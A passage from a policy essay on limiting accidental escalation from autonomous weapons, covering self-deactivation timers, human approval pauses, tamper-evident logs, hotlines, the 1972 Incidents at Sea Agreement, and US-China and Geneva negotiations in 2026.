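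Self-deactivation needs no radio link, and international law has long required forms of it for some mines. A 1907 Hague convention bans unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

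A similar time limit would have helped in Leys's story of the submersible that sank a cruiser during a ceasefire. With the earlier figures, six boats had an 84 per cent chance of sinking at least one ship during a 30-day ceasefire. If the boats deactivate after 20 days and the ceasefire begins on day 14, they are dangerous for only six days of it, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. The owner has to replace the boats more often, and an enemy that learns the time limit can keep its ships in port until it expires. The timer may also fail.

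Another safeguard is to pause an autonomous system until a person decides it should continue. A stock exchange can halt buyers and sellers together, but a military can pause only its own weapons, so it should pause them where waiting is least dangerous. For example, a ship's guns could shoot down incoming missiles automatically while a person decides whether to attack the battery that launched them.

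Requiring approval could stop the runaway exchange modeled earlier, in which each shot led to 1.2 further engagements. Suppose 0.9 of these are attacks on launchers, which now need an officer's approval. The other 0.3 continue automatically, so one accidental shot leads to fewer than 1.5 engagements in all unless officers approve more. Even if only one side adopts the pause, the exchange dies out, because the product of the two sides' numbers is 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36, which is below 1. But the enemy battery may fire again while the officer is deciding, and an officer who has learned to trust the machine may approve everything. Commanders may also switch the pause off in a crisis.

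### After the strike

Governments harmed by a weapon doubt claims that it malfunctioned, because an owner that attacked deliberately could claim the same. A tamper-evident log would give them something to check. For each entry, the weapon's computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. Each hash also depends on the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The owner could still rewrite the whole log, so it would have to regularly send the latest hash to somebody it does not control, such as a neutral government. The hash reveals nothing about the weapon. After an accident, the owner releases the entries and others check them against the hash it sent earlier.

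A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the log entries after the owner sent the hash. A faulty sensor can still produce a false record, and a weapon without a radio link cannot send a hash of the entries from its last minutes. Sending hashes by radio may also reveal the weapon's position.

Rivals can set up a hotline while giving up almost no military advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But India did not use its hotline to warn Pakistan about the BrahMos missile in 2022, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline would be more useful if rivals agreed beforehand what the first message had to contain. The injured state most urgently needs to know whether other weapons with the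 same fault are still active and how to avoid or stop them, though the owner may be unwilling to explain how to stop its own weapons.

How quickly a state admits that a stray weapon is its own depends on who is allowed to say so. If only a minister can, the admission may take hours. Governments could authorise a duty officer to confirm ownership and say that an investigation has begun, though the officer might occasionally reveal a secret operation or accept responsibility for someone else's weapon by mistake.

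States could also arrange inspections in advance by naming neutral experts and a laboratory where the experts could test a copy of the weapon's software. A hash deposited before the accident could show them that the copy matched the software in the weapon. Inspection would still expose secrets, and the experts may be unable to reproduce a rare error.

A state can pay compensation without admitting liability, and the payments cost little compared with a military campaign. The United States agreed on payments to the Belgrade victims within three months, but took nearly eight years to settle with Iran over Flight 655. A late payment does nothing to ease the crisis, and even a quick one may look like the price of a deliberate attack unless the state also changes how it operates the weapon.

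### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies often harassed each other in the 1960s. Ships crossed each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other, and pilots flew low over ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew.

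The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Its main rules are practical:

- Ships keep well clear of one another, and those watching a foreign formation do not hinder it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots approach with "the greatest caution and prudence" and do not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
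- Ships signal their intentions with agreed flags, lights and radio codes.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement sets no minimum distance, and its rules for ships do not apply to submerged submarines. A protocol added in 1973 also forbids simulated attacks on the other country's non-military ships.

After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow. The agreement also requires a yearly review. During the Cold War, delegations of naval officers met in alternate capitals, compared photographs and records, and argued about particular encounters. The meetings were mostly private, so an officer could acknowledge a mistake without publicly embarrassing his government. They continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and shot down a South Korean airliner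 in 1983.

*A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Sean Lynn-Jones, 1985) concluded that serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies had become less frequent after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, dozens of their warships shadowed one another in the eastern Mediterranean without a collision or an exchange of fire. However, the navies did not publish complete counts, and some of the decline might have happened anyway because relations were improving when the agreement began. The agreement survived when relations worsened again, which is better evidence that both navies found it useful.

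The American-Soviet agreement on safe manoeuvring did not end incidents at sea. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement could not settle whether the Americans were allowed to be there. CNAS notes that similar agreements between the United States and China from 1998 and 2014 have not stopped dangerous encounters either. The American and Soviet navies both operated far from home and could harass each other equally, whereas China objects to American patrols near its coast and may benefit from making them uncomfortable. Such rules work best against incidents that neither side wants.

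### An agreement for encounters without a captain

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, mainly for air and sea. States would agree on how their autonomous systems should behave near foreign forces, give notice when they send them into disputed areas, and keep a hotline for questions. They might also mark the systems to show how autonomous they are, or keep them out of certain zones. States could partly check compliance, because a foreign observer can see whether a drone keeps its distance without reading its code. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, argued for confidence-building measures on military AI, using the 1972 agreement as his example.

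Several parts of the old agreement depended on having a captain. A captain can answer an unexpected signal by radio, but a drone can do so only if its designers prepared for it. A captain can also judge what "well clear" means in the current weather and traffic. A programmer may have to choose a fixed distance, say 500 metres, and a rival that learns the distance can trap the drone by surrounding it with boats.

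A drone also has no crew who can explain its behaviour at the next review. The delegations would have to question its programmers and read its logs, which reveal more secrets than a captain's account of a near miss. A software update can correct a whole fleet, whereas a reprimand may make one captain more careful. But the update may also change behaviour that foreign crews have learned to expect.

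Having a crew on board also restrains the other side. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and hit its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring the drone down in the water. According to CNAS (2024), the fighter's behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A new agreement would therefore have to protect machines from harassment as well as control what they do.

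Tom Shugart's 2024 CNAS report on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific recommends giving them a way to signal that their owner has lost control. Ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require already warn others by showing two red lights, one above the other. A drone could broadcast an equivalent signal, though an attacker could misuse it and a rival might take it as an invitation to seize the drone. Shugart also suggests keeping armed uncrewed systems out of certain zones and banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems.

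Even without an agreement, a state could announce rules for its own machines. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a drone that fires only if fired upon. If every state adopted this rule, no drone should start a fight. But the rule works only if drones recognise attacks correctly. A single false detection would make a drone shoot, and the other side's drones would then have a real attack to answer.

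No government has yet concluded such an agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study whether one is feasible. One participant in a workshop for the project thought it had involved more hours of work on confidence-building measures for these systems than all previous efforts combined. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that states should act now, while the technology is useful enough to matter but still open to influence. An article in War on the Rocks is more cautious, because scenario exercises suggest that confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. If most of the danger comes from the few incidents during crises, an agreement that held only in calm times would leave most of that danger in place.

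### National policy and voluntary promises

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

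The Directive requires realistic testing and limits on time and area, which should reduce both civilian deaths and international incidents. But a later administration can rewrite it, and it does not oblige the United States to tell an injured state anything after a failure.

The State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Its signatories promise to test their systems, train staff against automation bias, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Declaration has no inspections or penalties. Most of its supporters are on friendly terms with one another, so it covers few of the pairs of states most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

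Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes confidence-building measures as an option when treaties are politically difficult. UNIDIR, which considers a blanket ban on AI unrealistic, also recommends them. Voluntary promises are easier to obtain because breaking them has few consequences, but this also gives rivals less reason to rely on them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

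In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The promise rules out fully automatic retaliation but includes no way to verify compliance. It also would not prevent a conventional weapon from destroying a missile launcher by mistake.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical Chinese statement that says "AI incidents" instead. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes'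 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By the end of November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons, since neither announcement mentions military systems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that they treat the two subjects separately. Most of the experts' examples in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were civilian, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. One expert, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, did discuss an incident affecting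 nuclear command systems, and thought news of it should quickly reach both leaders. If an autonomous boat sank a Chinese patrol vessel tomorrow, American officers would probably have to use the existing military lines.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. China's state news agency gave a more general version, in which Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

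The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither side has answered. If approving the operation is enough, a minister who sends self-targeting boats into a strait has provided the required human involvement, even if nobody approves the shot that sinks a foreign ship. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

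### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries are discussing wider rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. At a meeting in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish outlet.

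NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a mandate to finish a protocol within one year, warning that militaries were already deploying these weapons. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a United Nations committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, and campaigners counted more than 95 states at the conference that wanted a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest.

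The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States has generally preferred voluntary standards such as its Political Declaration, and Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites a Guardian report that Russia also prolonged the talks. Ukraine, which has tested autonomous weapons, was among the states willing to accept a protocol.

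The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. If the experts reach another deadlock, supporters could try to start negotiations in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They might then get a treaty sooner, but without the states whose autonomous weapons are most likely to encounter each other in a crisis.

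### Whether human control would prevent escalation

The proposed rules aim mainly to protect civilians. A ban on weapons that target people would do little to protect the ships, aircraft and radars whose loss is more likely to cause a crisis between two governments. The Geneva mandate also concerns applying humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, but many dangerous incidents would begin between states at peace. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is the rule most likely to help both protect civilians and prevent crises, because a weapon that behaves as its owner expects is less likely to hit a school or a neighbour's radar.

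Human approval does not reliably prevent mistaken strikes. People approved the attacks on Flight 655 and the Tornado, and in Belgrade they chose the wrong building. Human control probably helps limit escalation mainly by providing time. If a person has to approve each reply, the exchange of fire slows enough for someone to discover that the first shot was an error. A rule requiring approval before a weapon attacks another state's launchers would provide that time, but a rule requiring it only for a "major military operation" might not.

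Human control could also make the remaining accidents look more deliberate. In the earlier calm-time example, 30 hits on a radar were deliberate and 95 were accidental. If human approval prevented four-fifths of the accidents, 19 would remain, and the deliberate share of hits would rise from 24 to 61 per cent. A government that retaliated whenever it thought a hit was probably deliberate would not have retaliated for any of the 95 accidents before approval was required, but would retaliate for all 19 afterwards.

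Real governments do not follow a single threshold, and a rule that prevented 76 accidents would save lives whatever its effect on crises. A state that adopted the rule would still need to explain convincingly the strikes that went wrong. A tamper-evident log could record what the officer saw before approving a strike, so the government that was hit could check whether a reasonable person might have made the same mistake.
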